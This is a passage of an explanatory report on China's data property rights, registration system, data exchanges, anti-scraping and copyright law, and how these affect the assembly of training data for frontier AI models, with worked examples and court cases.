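# China's data property rights, data exchanges and export rules, and what they do to frontier model training

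## What frontier models are trained on, and how China came to treat data as an economic input

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. Developers build one by training a neural network on trillions of words of text, along with images and other material. Since 2020, China's leadership has classed data as a factor of production, the economist's term for a basic input such as land, labour or capital. It has drawn up rights over data, backed exchanges for trading it, and restricted exports of data and AI technology. The officials who designed this system were thinking more about factories, hospitals and banks than about chatbots. Whether it changes how anyone trains a frontier model depends first on what data the models are trained on.

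### The ingredients of a model

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large general corpus, and picks up most of its knowledge and command of language. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller, more specific datasets: worked demonstrations, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose outcome a program can score.

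Few labs publish how they train their models, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released most of the data, along with the code and logs, behind the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on another 1.9 trillion in what the team calls mid-training, which uses longer and more carefully chosen documents. For post-training, the team made five copies of the model and trained each in one field, such as search or office work. Each copy acted in a sandbox or talked to a simulated user, a verifier scored the result, and the training update favoured whatever succeeded. The team then merged the five copies and finished by training the merged model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

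Web text is the traditional base of training data. The K2 Team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of it, from 7.75 billion documents, and put only about 980 billion in the top tier. Its sources include Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), Wikipedia, court opinions, patents, medical abstracts, scientific papers and old books. Code comes from public repositories, and one such collection held almost 1.8 trillion tokens. How much of the total should be web text depends on the developer's preferences and budget. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a 2026 paper, compares four open recipes with web shares from 76.9% to 100%. The K2 Team derived its final recipe from a candidate with 36.8% web text, though the two works define their categories differently.

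Synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, fills much of the difference. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's tokens are synthetic. The team took some 250 million mathematics problems, had two openly available models write out solutions with their reasoning, then had one of them rewrite many of those solutions as study guides and dialogues. This produced more than three trillion tokens. The team did not check most of the answers, arguing that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps. For its later demonstrations, it used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both from Chinese labs, as teacher models. A model that anyone can download is therefore also a source of training data, and it can be sent across borders as easily as any other file.

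K2-Horizon competes with strong open models rather than the very best closed ones, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a European Union disclosure covering the model Claude Opus 5, suggests that the kinds of data it was trained on are mostly typical. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, from Common Crawl, code and other public datasets, its own web crawler and synthetic data. It also used sources that a university team would struggle to match: datasets under commercial licence, private datasets from unnamed third parties, chats from users who allow it, and text from physical books or papers that it acquired. The disclosure form requires ranges and yes-or-no answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the licensed material makes up a small or large share of the training data.

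People still supply some of the data directly. In its system card for the same model, Anthropic describes paid workers who choose between answers, test the model's safety and try to make it misbehave. Other workers label images, sound and text for models to learn from. In China, firms such as Baidu run dedicated centres where thousands of people do this labelling.

### Common text and scarce records

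Anyone with enough storage can download Common Crawl, and the public code and mathematics collections are equally open to Chinese and American labs. In *The People's Republic of Data*, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), who advise the US Congress, write that frontier developers have largely exhausted the open web and that public text has become a commodity that gives little competitive advantage.

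Open text is still worth having in quantity, and developers are still finding ways to get more out of it, but it does little to set one lab apart from another. When the K2 Team compared three recipes, it predicted that the one heaviest in web text would do best at the scale of its 32-billion-parameter model, even though that recipe had come last in small trials. But the team credits its largest gains to new and varied data, most of which it generated itself, often from public material.

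The common pool of training text is not especially Chinese either. *ZGCM-1* (2026), another fully open model, was trained mainly on curated English web text, with a controlled share of Chinese pages. A policy that frees up domestic data may therefore affect only a modest part of a pre-training corpus, although a lab in Beijing has to obey Chinese law on data collection whatever language the page is in.

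The data that remains scarce is held inside organisations, and includes maintenance logs, engineering designs, contracts, patient records and paywalled databases. Crawlers cannot reach it, and its owners often regard it as an advantage over competitors. To work around the shortage, the K2 Team built practice tasks for office work from 1.3 million PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that programmers had left in public code repositories. These files presumably resemble the working papers of a bank or a ministry only loosely.

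Physical-world data are scarcer still, because often nobody has recorded them. A robot learns from records of movement, which people have to produce by moving a robot or simulating one. The Commission's staff report that state-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei, and they expect China's huge base of factories and installed robots to become a rich source of data. That is plausible for robots and industrial systems, but the case is weaker for general-purpose models. Anthropic lists no video or audio among the training data of Claude Opus 5, and the Commission's brief has no example of a frontier model that improved because of factory records.

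### From strategic resource to factor of production

Chinese planners called data a "basic strategic resource" in the 13th Five-Year Plan of March 2016. Its later classification as a factor of production was part of a longer reform of China's markets. *Market-based Reform of Production Factors in China* (2022) recounts that China began to free its markets for goods in the late 1970s, but the markets for land, labour and capital lagged behind, and these factors went to inefficient uses. The Communist Party added data to its list of factors at a plenary meeting in 2019. In April 2020 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to correct this inefficiency. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline on improving market-based allocation of production factors* (2020), the plan covered land, labour and capital and also promised faster development of markets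 for technology and data. A summary of the reforms in Chongqing Daily (2020) described the task for data as growing a market and raising the value of the data traded.

Data fit this scheme awkwardly. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning agency, told Xinhua reporter Pan (2022) that data have no physical form, that use does not consume them, and that anyone can copy them without limit at almost no cost. Rules that work for a field or a machine, where one person's use prevents another's, do not settle who should control a dataset or who should earn from it.

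China still imposed controls on data early. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 set security duties for network operators. Two more laws followed in 2021. The Data Security Law classifies data by their importance to the economy and national security and sets handling duties to match, and the Personal Information Protection Law governs what firms may do with information about individuals. Around the same time, regulators were cracking down on large technology companies, starting in 2020 when they stopped the stock market listing of the payments firm Ant Group. The Commission's staff think the sequence was deliberate, and that Beijing made room for firms to profit from data only once it had the legal means to supervise them. The dates only partly support this reading. Beijing promised a data market more than a year before two of the three laws, but took its first substantial step towards one after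 all three, in December 2022.

That move was the Data Twenty, a joint policy document of the Central Committee and the State Council with twenty measures. It announced four systems, which Xinhua's *China unveils measures to build basic systems for data* (2022) lists as property, circulation and trading, income distribution, and governance. The drafters split control of data into rights to hold, to use and to operate, and did not decide who owns it. The full text, available in English as CSET's *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2023), mixes encouragement with caution. Officials are to make it easier for firms to obtain data, but treat trade in raw data "prudently". They are also to promote cross-border flows in both directions while reviewing foreign activity that may affect national security. The document is dated 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released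 ChatGPT, so training large language models can hardly have been its purpose.

AI became more central to data policy over the next few years. In 2023 the government founded the National Data Administration (NDA) to develop the data market. On the last day of that year, the NDA and sixteen other bodies signed a three-year plan to expand the use of data in about a dozen sectors. The plan's section on science explicitly commits them to building high-quality corpora and scientific datasets for training large models (CSET, *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, 2026). AI Plus, a State Council programme from August 2025, aims to expand the use of AI across industry, public services and government. The 15th Five-Year Plan (Hubei Daily, 2026) promises to deepen that programme and treats computing power, algorithms and high-quality data as supplies that the state should develop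 together.

### The agencies and the force of their rules

A lab deals with several agencies whose aims differ. The NDA, which is under the NDRC, wants data to circulate and writes the policies and guidelines for the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leans toward restriction. It reviews transfers of sensitive data abroad, and generative AI services before the public may use them. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) leads on technology export controls, which can cover models and training methods as well as machines. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plans for the sector, as in CSET's *"14th Five-Year" Plan for the Development of the Big Data Industry* (2022), and supervises data in manufacturing and telecommunications.

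Their work overlaps. The NDRC, the NDA and the industry ministry jointly issued the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (CSET, 2025), and the CAC and MOFCOM both signed the three-year plan. The Supreme People's Court, which is outside this group, tells lower courts how to interpret the statutes and selects model cases for them to follow. This gives it considerable influence where the statutes lack detail.

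What these bodies publish varies a good deal in force, and English-language reports tend to call all of it "regulation".

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; lower rules may not contradict it | Data Security Law (2021) |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds everyone, within the limits of the laws | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024) |
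| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binds firms in the agency's field; judges consult it but need not follow it against a law | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court | Lower courts apply it when they decide cases | Provisions on facial recognition (2021) |
| Policy document | Central Committee, State Council or an agency | Directs officials; gives a company no claim in court | Data Twenty (2022) |
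| Standard | National standards bodies | Binding if mandatory; voluntary if recommended, unless a rule, a contract or a reviewer relies on it | Security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |

Most of the measures that restrict data rest on statutes and binding rules, while most of those that promise more of it rest on policy. A lab is bound by the Data Security Law, for example, but cannot sue anyone under the Data Twenty, which is a policy document. Policy still matters a lot in China because officials answer to the Party for carrying it out, and a ministry or court may later give it legal force. Until then, a promised right depends on whether local officials and judges choose to honour it.

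### How a rule reaches a training run

A rule can affect training in four ways. It can add data, as when a city opens records that no crawler could have collected. It can change the cost or legal risk of using data that a lab could already get; a clear right to use a dataset might spare the lab a lawsuit, while a duty to check every source might add months of work. It can give the state information about the lab's work, as when the lab registers a dataset or submits a model for review. And it can restrict the movement of data and models across the border through reviews and licences.

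One provision of the Data Twenty may do several of these things at once, but it may help training less than it first appears to. It encourages public bodies to offer their data as products and services while keeping the raw records in place, so that outsiders can use the data without seeing the records. A bank can still run a credit check this way, but pre-training requires the model to process the text itself. Unless a lab may copy the records or train inside the agency's own systems, data offered this way adds nothing to its training corpus, even if the agency counts it as open.

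## Establishing who may hold, use and sell a dataset

A lab that must copy records, rather than query them where they are stored, needs a supplier with the right to hand them over. That supplier can be hard to identify. A truck's manufacturer, the haulage firm and the navigation software maker may all have the log of its journeys, and none of them is obviously the log's owner. Under the Data Twenty, each can hold some or all of the three rights instead of ownership.

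### Three rights and no owner

The Data Twenty named three rights, according to Huang, Fan and Song, who study data registration at Zhejiang University. One was for holding data resources (数据资源持有权), another for processing and using them (数据加工使用权), and the last for operating finished data products (数据产品经营权). The names suggested a production line, in which one firm holds the raw material, another processes it and a third sells the result. On 4 July 2026 the NDA published trial guidelines for registering the rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, and shortened the names to the holding right (数据持有权), the use right (数据使用权) and the operation right (数据经营权). The guidelines apply to data in any form, so a firm can claim any of the three rights in raw records or in a finished dataset.

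The holding right allows a party to keep data that it obtained lawfully, or to have someone else keep it, as a lab does when it rents cloud storage. The use right allows a party to process, combine and analyse data to improve its own business or to make derived data. The operation right allows a party to provide data to others, for payment or free, by transferring or licensing it, investing it in a company or pledging it as security for a loan. Some English translations, including the one in China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026), call this the "management right", which misleadingly suggests internal administration.

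The NDA does not mention model training in these definitions, but the use right fits it best. A lab that trains on a corpus without sharing it would then need only the holding and use rights. If it published the corpus, as the K2 Team did with most of its data, it would also need the operation right. The status of the trained model is less clear, since it is a file of numbers computed from the data and might itself count as derived data.

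A party can have one or more of the three rights. Several parties can also have the same right in the same data, and none of them can use it to exclude the others. *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建* (Zhang, 2025), a Wuhan University professor's survey of the Chinese legal debate, calls this parallel holding. If someone sells the same dataset twice, both buyers can keep a copy, provided each obtained it lawfully, whereas the law would have to pick one owner for a truck sold twice. The NDA's procedure therefore records who has which rights without naming an owner.

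### Who may register which right

Registration is voluntary. What a party may register depends on how it came by the data, under Article 21 of the guidelines:

| How the party came by the data | Rights it may register |
|---|---|
| Collected it in its own operations, or in operations it took part in | Holding, use and operation |
| Helped to generate it, and contracted with someone else to collect it | All three, in the data it receives |
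| Collected, generated or obtained it as a private individual | All three |
| Gathered public data with a crawler or similar program | Holding and use; all three only for products that do not largely replace the source's own |
| Merged it with other parties' data | Whatever the contract provides; if it is silent, holding and use, plus operation if the other parties consent |
| Derived it from data that it had a right to use | All three, in the derived data |
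| Processed it on someone else's behalf | None, unless a law or the contract provides otherwise |

Under the last row, a firm that labels a lab's images gets no rights in the images or the labels unless it negotiates for them. Under the second row, if a supplier collects the readings from a factory's machines, the factory can contract for a copy and register it in its own name.

A lab that licenses a dataset can register too, if the licence gives it the rights it claims. Older licences presumably do not describe rights in these terms. The NDA gave no guidance for such cases in its April 2026 draft, but in the final version it tells the registration body to ask for a supplementary agreement or make a reasonable judgement from the circumstances. A lab signing a new contract would be wise to name the three rights in it.

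### From application to certificate

The NDA leaves applications to registration bodies, which it selects from companies and public institutions nominated by provincial data offices. To qualify, a company needs at least RMB 100 million (about $15 million) in paid-in capital, two years' experience and a full-time review team. It may take applications from anywhere in the country but may not register its own data.

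The applicant submits a form, a description and a sample of the data, and evidence of where the data came from and who has rights in it. The form covers the dataset's size, period and region, how often it changes, and any restrictions such as a ban on resale or export. The registration body then has three working days to accept the application or explain what is missing. If it sends no refusal in that time, the application counts as accepted.

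Reviewers check the description of the data, whether its source was lawful and whether the rights to it are clear. If the applicant collected the data, they look at how it did so; if it obtained the data by agreement, they read the agreement. For derived data, reviewers first establish that the applicant had the right to use the original data, then look for a contract term that allocates rights in the derived data. If there is no such term, they compare the two datasets to see whether the new one differs substantially in content, form or structure and has markedly higher value. If a dataset includes personal information or important data, they also check that the applicant obtained it in line with the relevant statutes. The body must refuse registration if the source was unlawful, if a dispute over the rights is unresolved, if the applicant gave false evidence, or if registration could harm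 national security, the public interest or someone else's rights.

Chinese legal scholars had disagreed about how deep this review should go. Checking paperwork is quick but proves little, while checking the substance of every dataset is slow and requires expertise that a registry may lack. According to Zhang, most favour a substantive review. Zhang proposed that outside firms do it and that the registry check only the paperwork. The NDA instead asked registration bodies to have their own staff carry out a "reasonable and prudent" review. Since applicants submit a sample, the reviewers of a corpus of many terabytes would mostly be judging contracts and descriptions.

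If the application passes, the body posts a notice on the national registration system for five working days, giving the applicant's details, the dataset's name, a short overview and any restrictions. Anyone may object, and the body then has ten working days to investigate. An applicant with a good reason can ask to skip publication, which may appeal to a lab that does not want competitors to know what it has acquired. The body then stores a tamper-proof record and issues the certificate.

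The body has ten working days after acceptance to finish, excluding the five days of public notice. A straightforward application should therefore take at most 3 + 10 + 5 = 18 working days, or three to four weeks. The body may add up to ten more for complicated sources or very large datasets. A pre-training corpus would usually meet both conditions, so 28 working days is a safer estimate. Objections and requests for more evidence add further time.

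A certificate generally lasts no more than five years, and the holder can apply to renew it in the last six months. Training corpora change much faster. The holder can update the description or the period covered, but cannot use the update procedure for a major change of source. A lab that adds sources every month would probably do better to register each stable component separately than to register the whole corpus.

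### What a certificate proves

Under Article 31 of the guidelines, the certificate can serve as proof of rights in a data sale, as evidence in a dispute, and as proof of lawful possession or control when a firm puts data on its balance sheet, borrows against it or invests it. Officials can also rely on it when deciding which data firms to support. Firms that provide services for data trading must accept the certificate, and may not repeat the review or charge for it again without good reason.

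That last duty comes closest to the NDA's aim for the system, which is to reduce repeated compliance checks and make trading cheaper, according to MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026). If twenty labs want the same medical corpus, one source check might replace twenty. But the duty covers only service providers. A lab's lawyers may still want to see the underlying contracts, and a court can re-examine the facts behind the certificate.

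At any time while a certificate is valid, a person who thinks the register is wrong can file an objection with initial evidence. Either side can contest the registration body's finding in court, or in arbitration if they have agreed to it, and the body has to follow the outcome. A buyer who loses money because the body registered false rights, deliberately or through gross negligence, can claim damages from it. An applicant who lied is also liable.

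A certificate does not guarantee the quality or price of the data, which registration bodies may assess as a separate service. It also does not stop others from lawfully holding the same data. China IP Law Update noted that the April draft proposed no new enforcement right, and the NDA added none in the final version. If a competitor copies a lab's registered corpus, the lab still has to sue under an existing statute. The registration body keeps the file for at least twenty years, and state agencies can consult it where the law allows.

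### Pooling driving data

Suppose a carmaker has camera footage and steering records from its test fleet, and an AI lab has a large collection of simulated journeys. They merge the two datasets to train a driving model. Their contract covers costs and deadlines but not rights in the data.

The lab and the carmaker may each register the holding and use rights in the merged dataset, so both can keep training on it even if the partnership ends badly. Neither may register the operation right unless the other consents, and without that right the lab has no clear authority to license the dataset to another developer.

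Now suppose the lab uses the merged set to write 100,000 questions and answers about road hazards, each based on a few seconds of driving. The lab has the use right and the contract does not mention derived data, so reviewers would compare the new set with the old. Written questions differ from footage in content, form and structure. If their value is also markedly higher, the lab may register all three rights and sell the questions without the carmaker's consent. Its application would probably fail if it had only removed duplicates and converted the files to another format.

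A harder case is the most dangerous 2% of the footage with labels added. Every frame comes from the original, but the selection could be worth far more per hour. The NDA sets no threshold for "markedly" higher value and no method for measuring it, so different registration bodies may well decide such cases differently. Derived data must also respect the lawful rights and interests of all parties, and the carmaker could object that the new set lets buyers reconstruct its original records.

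These defaults favour the partner that is better at processing data, here the lab. A well-advised carmaker would claim a share of derived data in the contract, which reviewers look at first. The equal treatment of holding and use is easier to defend. Zhang cites the legal scholar Lin Huanmin, who argues that carmakers, dealers, insurers and entertainment services all help to produce a connected car's data and all need it to improve what they offer, so there is little reason to let one of them exclude the rest.

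### The older registers and the Datatang case

China already had another set of registers, for what officials call data intellectual property. The China National Intellectual Property Administration, which also handles patents and trademarks, began piloting them in November 2022, and they now cover 17 provinces and municipalities. These registers are for processed datasets that show some intellectual input, whereas the NDA also accepts raw data. Huang and colleagues explain that applicants in Zhejiang must show that the data was lawfully collected and processed by algorithm, and that the dataset has practical value and reflects intellectual effort. A dataset can therefore have a certificate from each system, and officials have not fully settled how the two relate.

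Interesse found in *Data as Intellectual Property in China* that most pilots check only whether an application is complete, and that only Shandong and Hunan review its substance. Most pilots treat the registration certificate as preliminary evidence of rights. Hubei goes further by barring holders of unregistered data from asserting rights against third parties who acted in good faith.

Zhejiang has been the most active province by far. By April 2026 it had received more than 80,000 applications, issued over 31,000 certificates and recorded more than RMB 14.5 billion (about $2.1 billion) in transactions, licensing and financing linked to registered data. Huang and colleagues regard these sums as a sign of real commercial use. But in their own research centre's survey of 1,049 respondents who registered data in 2025, only 171 had used it commercially, and three-quarters of those had built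 their own products. Based on the survey's percentages, about 26 had licensed their data, 13 had transferred it outright and 24 had done both, or at most 6% of the sample. More than half of the respondents valued their data below RMB 100,000 (about $15,000). Many had registered to build their reputation or deter copying, which a certificate can help with even if nobody buys the data.

The first case to bring a certificate from one of these registers before an appeal court concerned speech recordings, the usual material for training speech recognition. Datatang (Shujutang), a Beijing data company, had lawfully collected 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin and registered the dataset. Yinmu, a Shanghai company, offered a 200-hour portion on its website without permission. Datatang sued for more than RMB 700,000, claiming unfair competition and infringement of its data property rights, copyright and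 trade secrets. The Beijing Internet Court decided that the recordings were a trade secret and awarded RMB 102,300.

On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the award but rejected the earlier reasoning, according to the court's summary in China IP Law Update's *Beijing IP Court Releases 2024 Annual Cases* (2025). The 200 hours of recordings were not secret, because Datatang had released them to the public under a Creative Commons licence that barred commercial use. Copyright did not protect the collection either, because Datatang's selection and arrangement of the recordings lacked originality. The court instead found unfair competition under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause against dishonest business conduct, because Datatang had put money, technology and labour into collecting the recordings and Yinmu had broken the licence terms to attract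 its own users.

The certificate played a limited part in this. The judges accepted it as preliminary evidence that Datatang had obtained the data lawfully and had a property interest in it, which made Datatang's case easier to prove. They also said that an opponent can rebut such evidence, that companies can prove their interests without registering, and that a certificate's weight depends on the register's qualifications and standards of review. A certificate from a province that checks only paperwork should therefore count for less than one from the NDA's system, provided the NDA's reviewers do their job properly. No court ruling on this is available yet.

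The licence in this case matters to labs as much as the certificate. A lab that releases a dataset openly keeps its claims to it, and other labs that use the dataset have to respect the licence terms. Yinmu had redistributed the recordings, so the judges did not have to decide whether it is unfair to train a commercial model on data licensed for non-commercial use without redistributing the data. In its summary, the court condemned commercial use outside an open licence in terms broad enough to cover such training, but a lab could still argue that its conduct was fair. The award came to about RMB 510 per hour of speech, which would do little to deter a well-funded developer.

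In another case Huang and colleagues describe, a Nanjing court made a much larger award of RMB 30 million, including punitive damages, against a firm that had systematically extracted business analytics from an Alibaba service. This court too treated a certificate as important evidence, and it based liability on trade secret law and unfair competition. Wu and Dong (2025), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, analyse the Datatang ruling and propose legislation to confirm and protect property rights in datasets, since the courts still borrow rules from other fields.

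### Does splitting the rights make data easier to assemble?

The case for separation starts from an economic argument, which Zhang reports from Chinese scholars who cite Ronald Coase, that people trade resources efficiently only when they know who has rights in them. Deciding who owns data would take years. In September 2023 China's legislature placed data rights in the third category of its five-year plan, for subjects that need more study before anyone drafts a law. By defining smaller rights, the NDA lets trade begin without settling who owns the data. For example, a hospital can give a lab the holding and use rights in a set of records and keep the operation right for itself.

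How much bargaining this saves depends on who can grant permission. A lab that wants 50 datasets, each with four contributors, would need 200 consents if all the contributors had to agree, as joint owners might. If each contributor had its own operation right, the lab would need only 50 consents, one per dataset, and the contributors might compete on price. Requiring every contributor's consent would also leave the lab with fewer datasets. If each contributor has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all four agree is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, so the lab would expect to get about 33 of its 50 datasets. If it needed only one of the four to agree, it would almost certainly get all 50. In practice, refusals cluster because firms in one industry tend to share the same worries, but the lab would still expect to get more datasets when one consent is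 enough.

Under the NDA's rules, firms that collect data together may each register all three rights, so long as they break no law or contract. If they collect separately and merge the results under a contract that does not address these rights, each needs the others' consent before it can register the operation right. A lab may therefore have to ask one firm or all of them, depending on how the data was collected, which outsiders can easily get wrong. The register should help, since a buyer can check which rights a seller has, but only if the seller has registered.

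The split also does not remove the need for other consents. A firm that passes on personal information generally needs the individual's agreement both to the original processing and to the transfer, as Zhang notes, and an author keeps the copyright in a text when someone registers a dataset that contains it. For web text, these consents matter much more than the three rights. Some theorists would add to them. Yang (2025), in *Personal Data Propertisation in China*, discusses a proposal to make individuals the owners of their personal data and give the firms that process it a lesser right of use (usufruct). That might be fairer to the people concerned, but a lab that had to negotiate with each owner could hardly assemble records about a million people.

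Critics have long doubted that a data market can work while ownership is unsettled. DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource*, from Stanford University, argued early that such a market depends on clearly defined rights, and that the law did not define who owned data. The three rights fill part of that gap, but they are not exclusive, so a buyer cannot know that nobody else will sell the same data. This is a weakness for frontier labs, which would pay most for data that their competitors lack. A contract can stop the seller from supplying a competitor, but it cannot stop others who hold the operation right.

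Chinese civil-law scholars disagree about whether registration can repair this. One camp, as Zhang describes it, believes a register can only declare that someone holds data lawfully. On this view, property rights have to come from civil statutes, and no single party can solely control something many people helped produce. Others believe registration can confirm rights, since firms already exclude outsiders in practice by controlling access. Some of them would require registration for a transfer to take effect, to give buyers certainty and draw trade out of informal channels. Opponents reply that data change too quickly, and that the cost of checking every transfer would fall on the traders.

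Zhang takes a middle position, in which registration would help to prove a right and the holder could rely on it against people who obtained the data unlawfully, but not against other lawful holders. Zhang also adopts the scholar Sun Ying's suggestion that if someone buys data in good faith from a seller with no right to sell it, the true holder would have to license the buyer to use the data, but not to resell it. That would suit AI developers, because they cannot easily remove a dataset from a model once they have trained on it. The NDA's guidelines contain no such rule, so a lab that buys from a seller without that right still has to rely on its contract, damages or the courts.

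Chinese companies have managed without clear ownership for years, which is a more practical reply to the critics. *Governing Data Markets in China* calls it a paradox that the country's digital economy boomed while platforms fought in court over user data. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court reports that 95% of its data cases involved unfair competition, so judges already have a law they can apply. But the boom came largely from platforms exploiting data about their own users, so it does not show that a hospital or a machine-builder will sell records to a stranger. The Zhejiang survey suggests that most firms still keep registered data for themselves, and staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also find private firms hesitant to join the state-led market.

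Fragmentation may explain some of this. Wang and Zeng (2026) reviewed the local registers in *Exploration of registration models for the national integrated data market* and concluded that they had not fulfilled their expected role, mainly because there was no unified national system. The July guidelines provide one, so this explanation will soon be tested. Registration is starting from a low base. Huang and colleagues report that, under the NDA's approach, Xiamen had issued 83 certificates by February 2026 and the Hangzhou Data Exchange just over 300 by April. They list robotics among the industries in Hangzhou but mention no developer of general-purpose models.

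Nobody appears to have measured whether the split lowers the cost of assembling a training corpus. Zhang and Zhu (2025) complain in *Neither Consent nor Property* that regulators govern the AI data economy by intuition, and they simulate the data market because real figures are missing. Savings are most likely where a lab buys from a few hospitals, publishers or manufacturers that can each show a clean certificate and grant the use right on their own, and least likely where the corpus comes from millions of web pages whose authors will never register them.

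## Collecting web pages, published works and personal information

A lab that copies pages from the open web has no seller to vet and no contract to rely on. It may face claims from the website's operator, who can sue for unfair competition, from the authors, who can sue over copyright, and from the people whose details appear on the pages. Satisfying one does not protect the lab from the others. For example, a forum's operator may welcome crawlers that its users object to.

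### When scraping is unfair competition

Scraping means using a program to copy web pages or app content in bulk. For years, Chinese courts had no specific rule on scraping and relied on broader ones, such as the general clause on which the Datatang appeal was decided. A revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, added a clause on data to Article 13. A business must not use fraud, coercion, the evasion or breaking of technical controls, or similar means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts market competition (Feng, Deng and Xue, 2026, *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act*).

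The clause protects control over data, regardless of who owns it, which fits the three rights of the Data Twenty. A claimant must show that it controls the data, obtained it lawfully and put substantial money or effort into it. Data that users leave behind when they use a service may fail this test. When a game company sued a cloud gaming service for collecting players' account and game data, the Guangzhou Internet Court found no unfair competition. The players had largely created the data and had agreed to the collection, and the service had not broken through the game company's protections or interfered with its business.

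AI developers are most likely to violate the new clause by evading technical controls. Websites discourage scrapers by blocking addresses, limiting the number of requests, requiring a password, or posting a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler, but the legal scholar Kong Xiangjun thinks it should count as a technical control, since a website only needs to declare that it objects. Feng and colleagues worry that platforms could close off data as they please if every breach of their restrictions is unlawful, whatever the actual damage. Judges have not yet settled this under the new clause. A cautious lab would obey robots.txt anyway, because doing so is part of the national security standards for generative AI.

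Other conduct is clearly unlawful. The Guangdong High People's Court ruled against a firm that disguised its program as many real users of Weibo, a social network, to reach a restricted interface, and then sold the data it collected. If the data is public and the scraper used ordinary means, courts also consider how much data it took, what the data was worth and how the scraper used it.

Courts base damages on the claimant's loss or the scraper's gain. If neither can be established, the court may award up to RMB 5 million (about $700,000). Awards can be higher when the copying supports a competing business. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describes a Shenzhen judgment of RMB 19.5 million against a company that scraped trading data from a stock simulation platform and sold its own members a clone of the service.

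### The guiding cases and substantial substitution

In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court published its first set of Guiding Cases on data, the model cases that steer lower courts in a system without binding precedent. CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* summarises all six:

| Guiding Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | An app copied another platform's short videos, user data and comments and showed them to the public | Unfair competition |
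| 263 | A platform helped users to move their own data from another platform | Lawful, with explicit consent and within reasonable limits |
| 264 | An e-commerce firm collected and standardised factory prices that steelmakers had published | Lawful; the prices were not trade secrets |
| 265 | A learning platform made users give details such as their occupation before they could register | Unlawful; it needed only a phone number |
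| 266 | A "buy now, pay later" service collected information on creditworthiness | Lawful, with prominent notice and minimal collection |
| 267 | A person whom a court had ordered to hand over an online account supplied only the password | Not enough; the identity registration and linked phone number had to go too |

Case 262 matters most for training. Feng and colleagues report that the copying app carried 50,392 videos that matched the original platform's and still contained its proprietary code. Of the 19,079 user profiles attached to them, 15,924 also matched, and 127 comments were identical, including their order and punctuation. Users had made the clips, but the judges held that the platform had a business interest in the collection as a whole because it had spent heavily to collect, store and present them.

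The copying app lost because it had substantially replaced the platform's service. According to 叶 and colleagues, courts decide such cases by asking whether the scraper harmed the platform's competitive interests, whether it breached business ethics and good faith, and whether it used the platform's data to gain an advantage in a way that disrupts the market. 叶 and colleagues conclude that a developer would be liable if its model, built on scraped data, offered similar functions to the platform and drew away the platform's users.

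Judges developed the substitution test before the new clause took effect, and Article 13 does not mention substitution. It requires harm, which could include extra server costs as well as lost viewers. Kong would keep the old test as an exception, so that taking too little data to replace the other firm's business would not be unlawful. Case 264 supports this approach. If courts follow Kong, most pre-training should pass the test, because a language model trained on a recipe site among a billion other pages rarely replaces that site. A chatbot that answers the questions people used to take to one specialised site is less certain to pass.

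### Registering a crawl

The NDA's registration guidelines use much the same test. Under Article 21(4), anyone who scrapes data lawfully may register the holding and use rights, but may register the operation right only for products that do not largely replace the source's own products.

Many cases could depend on what counts as the source's product. A corpus of forum posts, stripped of names and shuffled with other text, is no substitute for visiting the forum. But if the forum also sells its archive to AI developers, the scraped corpus competes directly with that archive. A website can therefore strengthen its case by offering its own training dataset, and more websites may do so as labs start to pay for data.

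The registration body can check how a lab collected data from ten scientific databases, but it could hardly do the same for a crawl of ten million websites, each with its own restrictions. The lab would also still have to address the authors' rights.

### Copying works to train a model

China's Copyright Law gives authors control over reproduction, which explicitly includes digitisation. To train a model, a developer downloads, stores and filters works, converts them into tokens, and loads the tokens into memory in batches while the training program adjusts the model. 叶 and colleagues think the stored collection counts as a reproduction because it fixes the works in a stable form. Loading the tokens briefly into memory probably does not, since Chinese law does not treat temporary copying as reproduction.

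Some lawyers hope to use that distinction to argue that copyright does not cover training at all. For that to work, a lab would have to process works without keeping them, which is hard to reconcile with how labs prepare a corpus. The K2 Team, for example, graded trillions of tokens of web text before it chose what to train on. Courts have also read the exception narrowly. A Shanghai court held that a website went beyond temporary copying when it converted online novels into another format for its users and kept the results on its server.

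*China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another theory, that training does not use a work's expression. Copyright protects the particular way an author puts something, whereas training breaks the text into fragments and extracts statistical patterns. This reasonably describes what happens to most documents in a large corpus, but it is a weaker justification for storing copies, and it fails when the model can reproduce a passage.

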